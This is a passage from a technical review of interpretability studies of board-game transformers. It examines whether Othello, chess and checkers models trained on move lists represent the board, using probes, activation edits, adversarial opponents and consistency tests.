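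A nonlinear probe can compute colour from m and t, since c also equals |m + t| − 1 and two hidden units are enough to compute an absolute value. The probes of Li and colleagues could therefore have recovered colour even if the network did not represent it directly. Conversely, if the network had stored colour and turn separately, the linear probe for colour would have succeeded and the one for mine and yours would have failed.

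Labelling discs "mine" or "yours" suits the task because the network predicts moves for both sides. A move is legal if it traps a row of "yours" between the new disc and one of "mine", whichever side is moving. If the network labelled discs by colour, it would need one version of this rule for Black and another for White.

Attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) provide further evidence. Both teams found heads that draw only on the current player's moves, or only on the opponent's. In Hazineh and colleagues' network, nearly every head in the third and fourth layers did one or the other. Such heads can pick up which side placed each disc, but not whether it has flipped since. This may be why the mine/yours probe already reaches about 91 percent after one layer, while the remaining errors take several more layers to remove.

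Empty squares are easier for the network to identify, because a square that appears in the move list is never empty again. Nanda and colleagues could tell full from empty squares with 76.8 percent accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9 percent immediately after it.

Hazineh and colleagues note that most people would picture an Othello board in black and white. But a human player keeps the same colour for the whole game, so for someone playing black, "black" and "mine" always refer to the same discs. The network in effect changes sides after every move. Its use of "mine" rather than "black" is therefore weak evidence of whether it tracks the same facts as a player.

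Nanda and colleagues see the episode as an example of the danger of projecting human categories onto a network. They imagine a physics model with a neuron that represents the squared distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call the representation nonlinear, because recovering distance takes a square root, but one looking for squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity, would call it linear.

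### A chess network trained on human games

All the evidence for the mine/yours frame so far comes from networks trained on random games. Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues tried the same methods on the Othello network trained on human games and had poor results. That raised the question of whether a network forms an accurate representation of the board only when it learns from very large amounts of artificial data. Karvonen therefore turned to chess, where human games are plentiful, and trained a network on about 120 times as many games as the human Othello dataset contained.

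The larger of the two chess networks, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. Linear probes on its activations identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 74.7 percent for an untrained network of the same size. For the eight-layer network, the figures were 99.1 and 75.0 percent. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the smaller network and reached a similar level only at layer 12 in the larger one. Karvonen remarks that the larger network could have computed the board early and used the remaining layers to choose a move. Instead, it computed the board over twice as many layers and represented it slightly more accurately.

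Karvonen adopted the mine/yours frame, but the experiment does not test it. Karvonen trained one set of probes on positions with White to move and another on positions with Black to move. Within each set the side to move is constant, so "my pawn" always means "white pawn" in the first set and "black pawn" in the second, and a probe for colour would have worked just as well. The result shows that the board is linearly decodable once the side to move is known.

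The 99.6 percent score may overstate how well the board can be read out of the model. At any point in a game, at least half of the squares are empty, and many pieces go unmoved for so long that guessing the starting position can get most squares right, as in the earlier example.

Karvonen also reports an F1 score for each type of piece, which avoids the problem of the empty squares. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted rooks that are really there) and recall (the share of actual rooks that the probe identifies). The trained 16-layer network scored at least 0.98 on every type of piece, so its accuracy does not come from empty squares alone. The untrained network scored between 0.47 and 0.67 on pieces and 0.82 on empty squares.

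F1 does not solve the problem of unmoved pieces, because it gives a rook that has never left a1 the same weight as one that has crossed the board. Scoring only squares whose contents differ from the starting position would be a stricter test.

On a 64-square board, 99.6 percent accuracy means an average of about one wrong square in every four positions, so at least 74 percent of boards must be entirely correct. The eight-layer network averages more than one wrong square in every two positions.

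The F1 scores also suggest that mistakes are more common on the opponent's pieces. In the eight-layer network, all six piece types have higher scores when they belong to the side to move. The king, for example, scores 0.998 for the side to move and 0.985 for the opponent. In the larger network, every type except pawns shows the same pattern. Untrained networks show no consistent difference, so the pattern probably results from training.

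One possible explanation is that predicting the next move requires locating the pieces that could make it. Another is that the opponent has just moved, and recent changes are harder to decode, as Li and colleagues found in Othello. The differences are small, and Karvonen gives no margins of error for them. But they are a first sign that such a network represents some parts of the board less well than others, possibly the parts that matter less for its next prediction.

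### Too little data or the wrong kind?

Karvonen's result shows that human games can be enough to produce an accurate board, but it does not explain why the human-game Othello network did so much worse than the random-game one. Karvonen suspected that the human-game training set was too small. Li and colleagues had used about 112,000 human games, compared with 20 million random ones. But the chess experiment changed the game and the notation as well as the amount of data, so it cannot show whether the amount of data made the difference.

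The kind of training data could matter for two reasons. Human games often return to similar positions, so they give a network less variety to learn from. Human players also ignore most legal moves. To predict random play, a network has to identify every legal move, because all of them are equally likely, so it has to track every square that affects legality. A network can predict a strong player without tracking squares where nothing worthwhile is happening. It would then represent only part of the board, for much the same reason that a human player may.

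Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, provide the most direct comparison. They trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on equal numbers of human and random Othello games. When trained from scratch on 20,000 games, all seven predicted fewer illegal moves with human games than with random ones (17.7 against 26.8 percent for GPT-2). All seven also did better with the full set of about 112,000 human games than with two million random games (5.6 against 10.4 percent for GPT-2). The rate fell below 0.1 percent only with the full random set of more than 20 million games. Previous training on ordinary text did not generally help, and raised GPT-2's error rate on the full human set from 5.6 to 13.6 percent.

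For the same number of games, networks therefore seem to learn legal play faster from human data, which supports Karvonen's explanation. However, Yuan and Søgaard tested each network on the kind of game it had learned from, and human games are probably easier to predict. A network can find one legal move in a familiar position without representing every square accurately.

In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained networks on 22,607 human checkers games and on 16 million random games. They measured accuracy only on the 32 squares where pieces can stand. Including the other 32, which are always empty, would have raised an accuracy of 86.6 percent to 93.3 percent. The next table shows the best layer for each network, along with the results for Othello and chess.

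| Game and training data | Type of probe | Squares correct | Untrained | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, 112,000 human games | Nonlinear, colour | 90.6% | 74.2% | 64% |
| Othello, 20 million random games | Nonlinear, colour | 98.3% | 73.8% | 94% |
| Chess, 16 million human games | Linear, mine/yours | 99.6% | 74.7% | 98% |
| Checkers, 22,607 human games | Linear, mine/yours | 86.6% | 75.7% | 45% |
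| Checkers, 16 million random games | Linear, mine/yours | 87.2% | 75.7% | 47% |

The two checkers networks have almost the same probe accuracy, but the one trained on human games plays legally for much longer. Joshi and colleagues had each network generate 100 games and counted the legal moves before the first mistake in each. The totals were about 4,800 for the human-game network and about 100 for the random-game network. A probe can evidently recover a fair amount of the board even from a network that rarely gets far without an illegal move.

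The human-game network, by contrast, may play legally without tracking the board. Its games were almost all legal, although the probe got more than four of the 32 squares wrong. The training set was so small that the network processed each game more than 2,000 times over 600,000 steps of 100 sequences each. It may have memorised many of these games and reproduced their legal moves.

The evidence favors the amount of data as the explanation for the weak human-game Othello result, but not conclusively. A cleaner experiment would train one Othello network on human games and another on the same number of random games, then probe both on the same positions. It could also check whether the human-game network's errors fall mostly on squares that matter little for good play. If they did, the low score would suggest that the network tracks the board selectively, as a human player does.

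Yuan and Søgaard also claim considerably stronger evidence for a world model than earlier probing studies. They compared networks' activations with each other rather than with the true board. For each pair of networks, they looked for a linear map from one network's activations to the other's, then measured how closely the mapped activations matched using cosine similarity, which is 100 percent for two vectors that point in the same direction. The similarities ranged from 69 to 97 percent, although the abstract mentions 99. Yuan and Søgaard take this as a sign that the networks have learned the same board.

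But all of these networks read the same moves, so their activations could be similar because they share information about the move list, such as how long the game has lasted. The networks in this comparison were also trained on only 20,000 games, and their top predictions were illegal about 15 to 38 percent of the time. Close similarity between networks that make this many errors is weak evidence that they represent the board accurately. Probes are better suited to the question because they compare the activations with the actual position.

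### Structure among the squares

Linear probes treat the board as a list of unrelated facts. In Othello they find 192 directions in the activations, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. The method doesn't connect "mine on D4" with "mine on D5" or "yours on D4". A person who knows the game has separate ideas of a square and a disc, and can combine any disc with any square.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for a similar division in the random-game Othello network. Their probe learns one vector r for each of the 64 squares, one vector f for each of the three labels, and a linear map that turns the activations into a matrix B. The score for a given label on a given square is rᵀBf, so the probe multiplies each number in B by the matching entries of r and f and adds up the results.

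This probe used 52 numbers for each square and two for each label, and it reached 99 percent accuracy. It had 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Interventions based on it also changed the network's predicted moves as expected, although such experiments raise further questions.

The saving in weights is smaller than it looks, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Two directions per square are enough to separate three labels, so linear probes need only 65,536 weights, and the new probe uses about 14 percent fewer. Lee and colleagues also show that a version with 64 numbers for each square reproduces the original linear probes almost perfectly, which is expected because a probe of that size can express any set of linear probes. The evidence for shared structure therefore rests on the smaller versions, which compress the squares only a little.

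When Lee and colleagues plotted the square vectors in three dimensions, the vectors formed a curved surface on which the rows and columns of the board were visible. The network had received 60 unrelated tokens, with no indication that D4 is next to D5.

Li and colleagues had earlier plotted the weights of their probes and also found the grid, but a jumbled version appeared in probes on an untrained network too. They suggest the shape may partly reflect correlations between neighbouring squares. The grid is clearer in trained networks, so training probably contributes to it. But a plot of probe weights does not show that a network can use the geometry of the board as masters do.

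Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without choosing labels in advance. It approximates each activation vector x as b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, and each fᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current position. Training pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on an Othello network and another 500 on a chess network. They compared the features with facts about the board only after training.

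Many features reflected superficial properties of the input, such as the presence of a certain token. Others corresponded closely to the position. One, for example, was active when the side to move had a knight on f3, and was correct more than 95 percent of the time. This supports the probe results, since nobody had trained the autoencoder to detect knights.

Karvonen and colleagues measured the match in two ways. For coverage, they found the single feature that best predicts each of 768 facts about a chess position (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and averaged the F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they kept only the features that were at least 95 percent precise on 1,000 games and used them to rebuild the positions in another 1,000. They didn't count empty squares, so these could not raise the score. They acknowledge that both measures depend on which facts a researcher thinks to list,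 and that another way of rebuilding the board might give different results.

Board reconstruction also allows for features that respond to several pieces at once. A feature active only when the king has castled behind three unmoved pawns would identify four squares with high precision, although it would be inactive in most positions that contain any one of those pieces. Such a feature would be the closest thing in a network to a player's chunk. Researchers could test how close the resemblance is by checking whether these features match the groups of pieces that players recall together.

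### A board rebuilt at every move

A network and a human player form their representations of the board differently, however similar those representations are. A player at the table can look at the position, while a blindfold player has to remember it and change a few squares in a mental picture after each move. If the CHREST model is right, the player makes these changes one piece at a time.

A transformer cannot update a finished board from the previous move, because each layer can use only what the layer before it produced for the current and earlier moves. At move 30, the third layer can use the second layer's results for move 29, which may include a rough version of the board, but not the accurate board that probes find four or five layers later. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network that updated the board one move at a time would need as many layers as the game has moves. An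 Othello game has up to 60 moves and the network has eight layers, so the network must work out much of the position again from the move list at every turn, processing many earlier moves in parallel.

Nanda and colleagues were surprised to find that the network represents which discs the latest move has flipped. A linear probe for this reached an F1 score of 0.97. A player would need the same information to update a mental picture of the board after each move. The researchers regard the result as a clue to how the network computes the rest of the board, but the full procedure remains unknown.

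Probe accuracy also falls towards the end of Othello games. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may not need the whole board by then, because simpler rules can identify the legal moves. The drop may therefore have a different cause from the memory lapses of a tired blindfold player.

The difference in method suggests that errors should last longer in a blindfold player than in a network that rebuilds the board. If the player forgets that a bishop has moved, the mistake will probably last until something contradicts it, because the player bases each new picture on the previous one. The network could misplace the bishop after one move and have it on the right square after the next. Average accuracy would be the same in both cases, but researchers could tell them apart by following individual squares through a game and measuring how long each error lasts, both in a network's activations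 and in a blindfold player's answers.

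## Does the model use the board that a probe finds?

A network could represent the board accurately without using it to choose moves. To test this, researchers edit the board in the activations and check whether the predicted moves change to match. Such edits work very well in an Othello network trained on random games and fairly well in two chess networks trained on human games. But Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the board had no causal role in most of their 24 chess networks. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers examined different layers.

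### Changing one disc in Othello

If Black opens with C5, the disc on D5 turns black, and White can then play C4, C6 or E6. If D5 were still white, C6 would be illegal, and B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. Li and colleagues tried to produce such changes by editing the model's activations without changing the move list.

They let the network process the moves up to a chosen layer and applied a nonlinear probe to x, the activation vector at the latest move. Next they computed a loss L, which is high when the probe gives the desired board (here, the one with D5 white) a low probability. They then changed the activations to reduce this loss:

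x' = x − α ∂L/∂x

The term ∂L/∂x measures how L changes with a small change in each of the 512 activations, and α sets the step size. Training a network uses the same method but adjusts the weights instead of the activations. After several steps, the probe's output matches the desired board, and the next layer receives the edited vector.

A single edit tends not to last, because the next layer also draws on the vectors at earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the edited disc had changed back by the following layer. They therefore repeated the edit after every layer up to the last, and in that example the network eventually stopped reversing it. They got the best results by starting at the fourth of the eight layers. The first layers do not yet contain a reliable board, and editing only the deepest layers leaves the network too little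 computation to work out new moves.

The test used 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves on each altered board with the network's N most likely predictions. They counted both the illegal moves on the network's list and the legal moves missing from it. Because the two lists are equally long, each illegal move on the network's list means a legal one is missing, so every wrong prediction counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors per board therefore means that the network found exactly the right set of moves in at least 94 percent of cases.

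Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with a single addition at each layer, x' = x + αp, where p is the vector of weights that their linear probe uses for one label on one square. The probe's score for that label is the weighted sum p·x, so adding αp raises it by α times the squared length of p. To turn D5 white when it is White's turn, for example, they would add the vector for "mine on D5". They could also erase a disc by adding the vector for "empty" on that square.

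| Edit to the random-game Othello network | Errors without edit | Errors with edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient steps, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Vector addition, changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Vector addition, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Vector addition, second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtracting the "just flipped" vector | 1.69 | 0.49 |

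This is strong evidence that the model uses the board that the probe finds. An edit that changed only the probe's reading would leave the predicted moves unchanged, and one that just damaged the network would make the predictions worse. Neither would lead the network to predict the legal moves of a different board, especially one that no game can reach. The edits to recently flipped discs were less effective, so the network may depend less on that information.

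The experiments show that changing the board inside the network is enough to change its moves, but not that the network always derives its moves from that board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the 30th move, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the right board, which fits their suggestion that simpler rules are enough late in the game. But changing the board by vector addition still changed the moves in the second half of the game, so the network was using the board then too.

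### The missing result for human Othello games

All the error counts in the table come from the network trained on random games. For the network trained on championship games, Li and colleagues published only maps of which squares affect a prediction. They made these maps by editing each square in turn and recording how far the probability of the network's top move fell. The squares that mattered in the random-game network were almost always those that made the move legal, while many other squares also mattered in the championship network.

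Li and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of strategy, since a good move depends on more of the board than a legal one does, which would make the human-game network more like a player. But their probe got about a tenth of the squares wrong in this network, so an edit meant for one square could easily have changed something else. The maps don't show whether the network uses the whole board or the edit changed more than the intended square.

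Error counts before and after editing would help settle this, but neither Li and colleagues nor Nanda and colleagues published any for this network. The poor results that Nanda and colleagues had with it, according to Karvonen, may reflect a poor probe, because an edit can only be as precise as the direction it follows. It is therefore unknown whether this network uses its board.

### Deleting a chess piece

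Karvonen's chess networks provide the best evidence about models trained on human games. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen let the network choose a move, such as a white pawn from c2 to c3. Karvonen then subtracted the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" from the activations at several layers, without changing the move list, and drew five new moves according to the network's probabilities. These moves were checked against both the real board and a copy without the pawn.

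| Network | Legal on the real board | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

Without the edit, about 60 percent of moves were illegal on the altered board, typically because they used the missing piece. With the edit, only 8 percent of the larger network's moves were illegal. Karvonen could raise the share of legal moves to about 98 percent by searching for a suitable edit strength for each move. But the search chose the strength by checking whether the resulting moves were legal, so 98 percent is an upper limit.

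The share of moves that were legal on the real board fell from 99.9 to 85.4 percent, partly because the edit made the network's play less reliable and partly because it worked as intended. With the pawn removed from c2, for example, the network may move its queen from d3 to c2, which is legal only on the altered board. Since 92.0 percent of the edited network's moves were legal on the altered board and 85.4 percent on the real board, at least 6.6 percent must have been legal only on the altered board. Without the edit, that figure was at most 0.1 percent.

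Those moves help rule out the explanation that subtracting the vector only makes the network less likely to move the pawn. That effect alone would not explain why the network puts another piece on c2.

Karvonen's edits to single layers of the smaller network support the same conclusion. The success rate was 85.5 percent for an edit at the fifth layer but 42.5 percent at the eighth and last, hardly better than the 41.0 percent without an edit. The edit works only when later layers can still compute moves from the changed board. If the vector acted directly on the scores for particular moves, it should have worked well at the last layer too. At the first layer, the rate was 7.7 percent, so an edit that early evidently disrupts the network.

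The edits were imprecise. After Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the probe's confidence in the other pawns also fell. Their vectors may overlap with the one for c2, in which case weakening that vector would weaken the others too. These side effects could account for some of the 8 percent of moves that remained illegal.

The test is also narrower than the Othello one. Karvonen always deleted a piece that the network was about to move, and that piece's location is the one most obviously relevant to the move. The results don't show whether the network also uses the locations of other pieces, such as an enemy bishop or a rook in the far corner. Human players seem to keep track mainly of the pieces that matter for their decision, so comparing the network with them would require deleting other pieces too.

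### Opponents that try to provoke an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity call a network sound if its reply is legal after every possible sequence of legal moves, so a single counterexample proves a network unsound. To find counterexamples, they had programs play White against the networks. These programs made only legal moves but tried to steer the game towards positions in which the network would make an illegal one.

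The most effective opponent looked one move ahead and played the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to any single illegal reply. A second opponent played the move after which a linear probe on the network was most wrong about the board. If the network relies on the board that the probe finds, it should tend to make illegal moves when that board is wrong. For comparison, Balogh and Jelasity also included an opponent that picked legal moves at random.

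They trained 24 networks with 12 layers each, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training objectives. Two sets contained human games, one contained games by the chess engine Stockfish against other engines, and three contained random games. Some networks learned to predict the next move, and others learned to give equal probability to every legal move. Half of each kind also learned to make the board readable by a linear probe at the last layer.

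The next table covers the six networks with the usual objective. Each game began with opening moves from the network's training data, and then the opponent took over. The network chose each part of its move from its four most likely options. The last three columns give the percentage of games in which each opponent provoked an error.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Random opponent | Opponent seeking illegal replies | Opponent seeking probe errors |
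|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.34% | 96.3% | 99.8% | 96.1% |
| Random, 2 million | 99.14% | 88.6% | 99.5% | 89.5% |
| Random, 10 million | 99.86% | 70.3% | 95.8% | 70.6% |
| Human, 500,000 (high quality) | 96.40% | 95.4% | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| Engine, 8 million | 99.77% | 32.6% | 78.7% | 36.6% |
| Human, 16 million (Lichess) | 99.85% | 24.6% | 65.4% | 24.0% |

None of the networks was sound, though more training data helped in every case. The networks trained on large sets of human or engine games seemed much more reliable than the one trained on 10 million random games, although all three made legal moves more than 99.7 percent of the time in ordinary games.

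Balogh and Jelasity argue that this advantage is misleading because a network trained on human games concentrates on a few sensible moves, which tend to lead back to familiar positions. To test this, they started the Lichess network from random legal openings and had it always play its most likely move. The strongest opponent's success rate rose from about 39 percent with familiar openings to 67, 79 and 86 percent after 20, 40 and 60 random moves. The purely random opponent's rate rose from 11 to 50 percent after the longest openings. How well the network follows the rules thus seems to depend on the kind of position, as a master's memory does, although recalling a position and moving legally in it are different tasks.

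The length of the games probably also contributed to the difference. When the Lichess network always played its most likely move, its games against the random opponent lasted only about 50 moves after the opening, and 89 percent contained no error. Most must have ended normally, then, presumably because a network that imitates human players soon checkmates an opponent who moves at random. The games of the network trained on 10 million random games lasted about 107 moves, which gave it more chances to make an error. When this network always played its most likely move, about half of the strongest opponent's successes against it came from the network wrongly predicting the end of the game, which Balogh and Jelasity also counted as an error.

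Many networks broke down suddenly after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks lack an abstract board independent of the game's length. However, these were GPT-2 networks, which learn a separate vector for each place in the input, and training never adjusted the vectors for places beyond the longest game. The breakdown may therefore have little to do with the board. LLaMA networks, which have a different design, could sometimes predict legal moves past this point.

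### Evidence that the board has no effect

The second opponent's results suggest that probe errors and illegal moves have little to do with each other. This opponent was meant to mislead the probes, and they did make far more mistakes than in ordinary games. But the networks made illegal moves about as often as they did against the random opponent, and less often when they always played their most likely move (54 percent compared with 67 percent for the network trained on 10 million random games).

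Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the illegal moves that this opponent provoked were legal on the board that the probe decoded. An illegal move caused by a faulty board should be legal on that board. Only 19 percent of the Lichess network's illegal moves passed this test, and 14 to 39 percent did for the other five networks in the table. These percentages are low, but how low is hard to judge without knowing how often a random illegal move would pass.

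A third piece of evidence comes from gradients. Balogh and Jelasity calculated which change to the last-layer vector x would most improve the network's move prediction and which would most improve the probe's board. They compared the two directions by cosine distance, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones. The averages for the 24 networks were between 0.966 and 1.000, so at this layer the change that most improves the board does almost nothing to improve the move prediction.

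Finally, a probe can decode information about the board that barely helps the network play. When Balogh and Jelasity trained the Lichess network together with its probe, probe accuracy rose from 97.0 percent to practically 100, but the network played little better. Its rate of legal moves in ordinary games stayed about the same (99.85 percent before, 99.83 after), and the strongest opponent's success rate fell only from 65 to 62 percent.

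### Do the two results conflict?

The studies agree about the last layer. Balogh and Jelasity probed only that layer, which is followed by just a linear map from the vector to the scores for the next token. Karvonen's edits had almost no effect there either, and Li and colleagues also failed when they edited only the deepest layers. The edits worked in the middle of the network, where several layers could still use the board to compute moves. Since each layer adds its results to the vector it receives, a board from the middle layers can remain in the last one after the model has finished using it, and a probe there may be detecting that unused board.

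Another difference is that Balogh and Jelasity's probes labelled pieces by colour, whereas Karvonen's labelled them as "mine" or "yours". Balogh and Jelasity's probes were less accurate than Karvonen's when fitted after the network was trained, but at least as accurate when trained together with a network on a large set of games. If the networks represent pieces as "mine" and "yours", a linear probe for colour will sometimes misread a board that the network represents correctly. An opponent that looks for the probe's errors would then lead the game to positions that are difficult for the probe but not for the network.

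The two methods also test different things. Karvonen changed the representation and kept the moves fixed, so any change in the predictions must come from the edit. Balogh and Jelasity used an opponent that changed the moves, which affects everything the network computes, and checked whether the probe and the network made errors at the same points. Those errors might not coincide even in a network that relies on its board representation, since a player can know where every piece stands and still overlook a pin.

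The kinds of error support this explanation. Balogh and Jelasity found that only two kinds clearly show a mistaken board: moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece. The most common errors in all their networks included moving a piece that was blocked or had to deal with a check, and making moves such as jumping over another piece or castling illegally. A network that had learned the rules incompletely could make these errors even with every piece in the right place.

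Soundness is also a much stricter standard than use. If a network makes legal moves 99.85 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will make at least one illegal move in about 7 percent of games in which it plays 50 moves. A blindfold player who attempts an illegal move in 7 percent of games is still using a mental board.

The two studies also used different notation. Karvonen's networks read and wrote moves such as Nf3, which name the piece, while those of Balogh and Jelasity used pairs of squares such as g1f3. A network that has to write "N" may depend more on knowing which piece is on which square. Neither study varied the notation alone, so its effect is unknown.

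The evidence for use is strongest for the random-game Othello network, which adjusts its moves to almost any single change to the board. Karvonen's chess networks also adjust their moves when the piece they are about to move is deleted. Balogh and Jelasity's results show that a nearly perfect board in the last layer can have little influence on play, but not that their networks ignored the board in earlier layers. The next step is to repeat Karvonen's deletions in the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's 24 networks. Deleting pieces that play no part in the next move would also show how much of the board each network uses, and whether that depends on the kind of games it learned from.

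## Does the model keep one consistent board or apply many partial rules?

A network can use the board represented in its activations but use it inconsistently. It might predict different moves for the same position depending on which moves led to it, or apply rules that work on one part of the board and fail on another. In tests of consistency, the Othello network that Li and colleagues trained on random games did almost perfectly, while the one they trained on championship games mostly failed. Studies of single neurons suggest that even the random-game network computes its board from many local rules, some of them unreliable on their own. The two findings are compatible because many unreliable rules can together produce a board that is nearly always right.

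### Two ways to reach one position

A network can make a legal move without representing what is on the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

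Othello has a milder form of the same problem. White has the same three replies (C4, C6 and E6) whether Black opens with C5 or D6, although the discs are on different squares. The difference affects which moves are legal only later. After White replies C6, for example, Black can play C7 if the game began with C5, because C7 traps the disc on C6 against the one on C5, but C7 is illegal if the game began with D6. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, guarantees that any two distinct states differ in at least one possible continuation, but that continuation may be many moves long.

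Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this theorem. Their distinction test takes two different boards and looks for continuations that are legal on only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts on one board and rejects on the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct.

Their compression test takes two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, as in this example:

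| | C5, C6, D6 | D6, C6, C5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black's first move | C5 turns D5 black | D6 turns D5 black |
| White's reply | C6 turns D5 white | C6 turns D5 white |
| Black's second move | D6 turns D5 black | C5 turns D5 black |
| Black discs | C5, D4, D5, D6, E5 | C5, D4, D5, D6, E5 |
| White discs | C6, E4 | C6, E4 |
| White's legal moves | C4, E6 | C4, E6 |

A network with one consistent board should accept C4 and E6 in both cases, and should allow the same moves from then on. To test this, Vafa and colleagues had the network continue the game 30 times from one sequence, using only moves it gave a probability above 1 percent. They then checked whether each of those moves also had a probability above 1 percent after the other sequence. If even one move in the 30 continuations did not, the network failed for that pair.

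| Othello network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-game network's scores are strong evidence of consistency, but the championship network's zero is harder to interpret, partly because the compression test is very strict. With 30 moves left to play, the test makes up to 30 × 30 = 900 comparisons for each pair. A network that was consistent on 99.5 percent of them, with independent errors, would pass for only 0.995^900, or about 1 percent, of pairs.

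The 1 percent threshold also favors the random-game network. That network gives every legal move about the same probability, well above 1 percent, and illegal moves almost none, so the threshold separates legal from illegal moves. A network that imitates champions gives low probabilities to legal but bad moves as well. If such a move has a probability of 1.1 percent after one sequence and 0.9 percent after the other, the test counts this as a disagreement about the rules. Balogh and Jelasity designed their own test to avoid such thresholds, which they consider too sensitive. The test positions also came from simulated random games, so they were unlike anything in the championship data.

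Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues does not use the threshold. They had each network play out games using its own predicted moves, but replaced some of those moves with other legal moves chosen at random. Without replacements, all of the championship network's games were legal from start to finish. With a tenth of the moves replaced, only 5 percent of its games were fully legal, compared with 97 percent of the random-game network's.

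Even rare detours often led to illegal moves. When each move had a 1 percent chance of replacement, 66 percent of the championship network's games remained legal. A game has up to 60 moves, so about 45 percent of the games would have contained a detour. If all the games without a detour were legal, roughly three quarters of those with one must have included an illegal move. The championship network evidently plays legally only while the game stays close to the ones it learned from. Balogh and Jelasity's opponents similarly provoked chess networks into illegal replies.

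It is less clear whether the championship network failed because it had too few games or because people had played them. Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues, which trained networks on routes through Manhattan, suggests that the kind of data matters. A network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes scored 0.10 for compression and 0.20 for distinction recall. One trained on 31 million routes, each the shortest under slightly altered street lengths, scored 0.05 and 0.24. Ten times as many purposeful routes therefore hardly helped. A network trained on 91 million random walks scored 0.50 and 1.00.

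The threshold favors random walks too, but the detour results were similar. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the turns with the network's least likely legal turn, 4 to 6 percent of routes remained valid for the networks trained on purposeful routes, compared with practically all for the network trained on random walks. By analogy, a network trained on many human games could still be unreliable in positions that people avoid. But Vafa and colleagues did not test a network like Karvonen's, which was trained on millions of human games.

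### Which boards does a network treat as alike?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested consistency differently, by teaching networks a new task. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all move sequences leading to the same board had the same label. They then fine-tuned a network (trained it a little further) on 100 labelled examples and had it label other positions. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels.

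There is no correct label for a board that the network has not seen labelled. However, a network that generalises by board should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board. Across many sets of labels, it should also often give different labels to different boards. The researchers scored both tendencies, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative network. They used different orderings of the same ten moves so that a network could not succeed just by checking which squares appear in a sequence.

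The networks learned to predict moves from 20 million games, and nearly all of their top predictions were legal. But the trained transformer treated identical boards no more consistently than an untrained one (0.703 compared with 0.708), and it was worse at separating different boards (0.624 compared with 0.843). In four other architectures, training raised consistency from 0.23–0.47 to 0.56–0.68, but again made the networks worse at separating different boards.

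Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves. The trained transformer's separation score was 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. The transformer would therefore tend to confuse the position after C5 with the position after D6, since White has the same three replies in both. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board often had some squares wrong but still implied the correct set of legal moves.

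The networks may still represent the rest of the board. In the same study, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to report which side had more discs, and it was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for an untrained network. On whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, the transformer scored 96.5 percent and the untrained network 85.5 percent. Move prediction had taught the transformer a good deal about the board that legal moves alone would not reveal, even though the random-label test had made it seem no better than an untrained network.

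The scores also depend on how many labelled examples the network learns from. With 500 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer's separation score rose to 0.853, while its consistency fell to 0.578. The test seems to measure which similarities a network relies on when it has few examples, rather than everything it represents.

### One rule for part of one row

To find out how a network computes its board, researchers have examined the individual neurons in its feed-forward steps. Each neuron computes one number from the activations and adds a fixed vector to them in proportion to that number. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report, studied the random-game Othello network and concluded that it probably relies on many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. They found a neuron in the second layer that appears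 to implement the following rule:

If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

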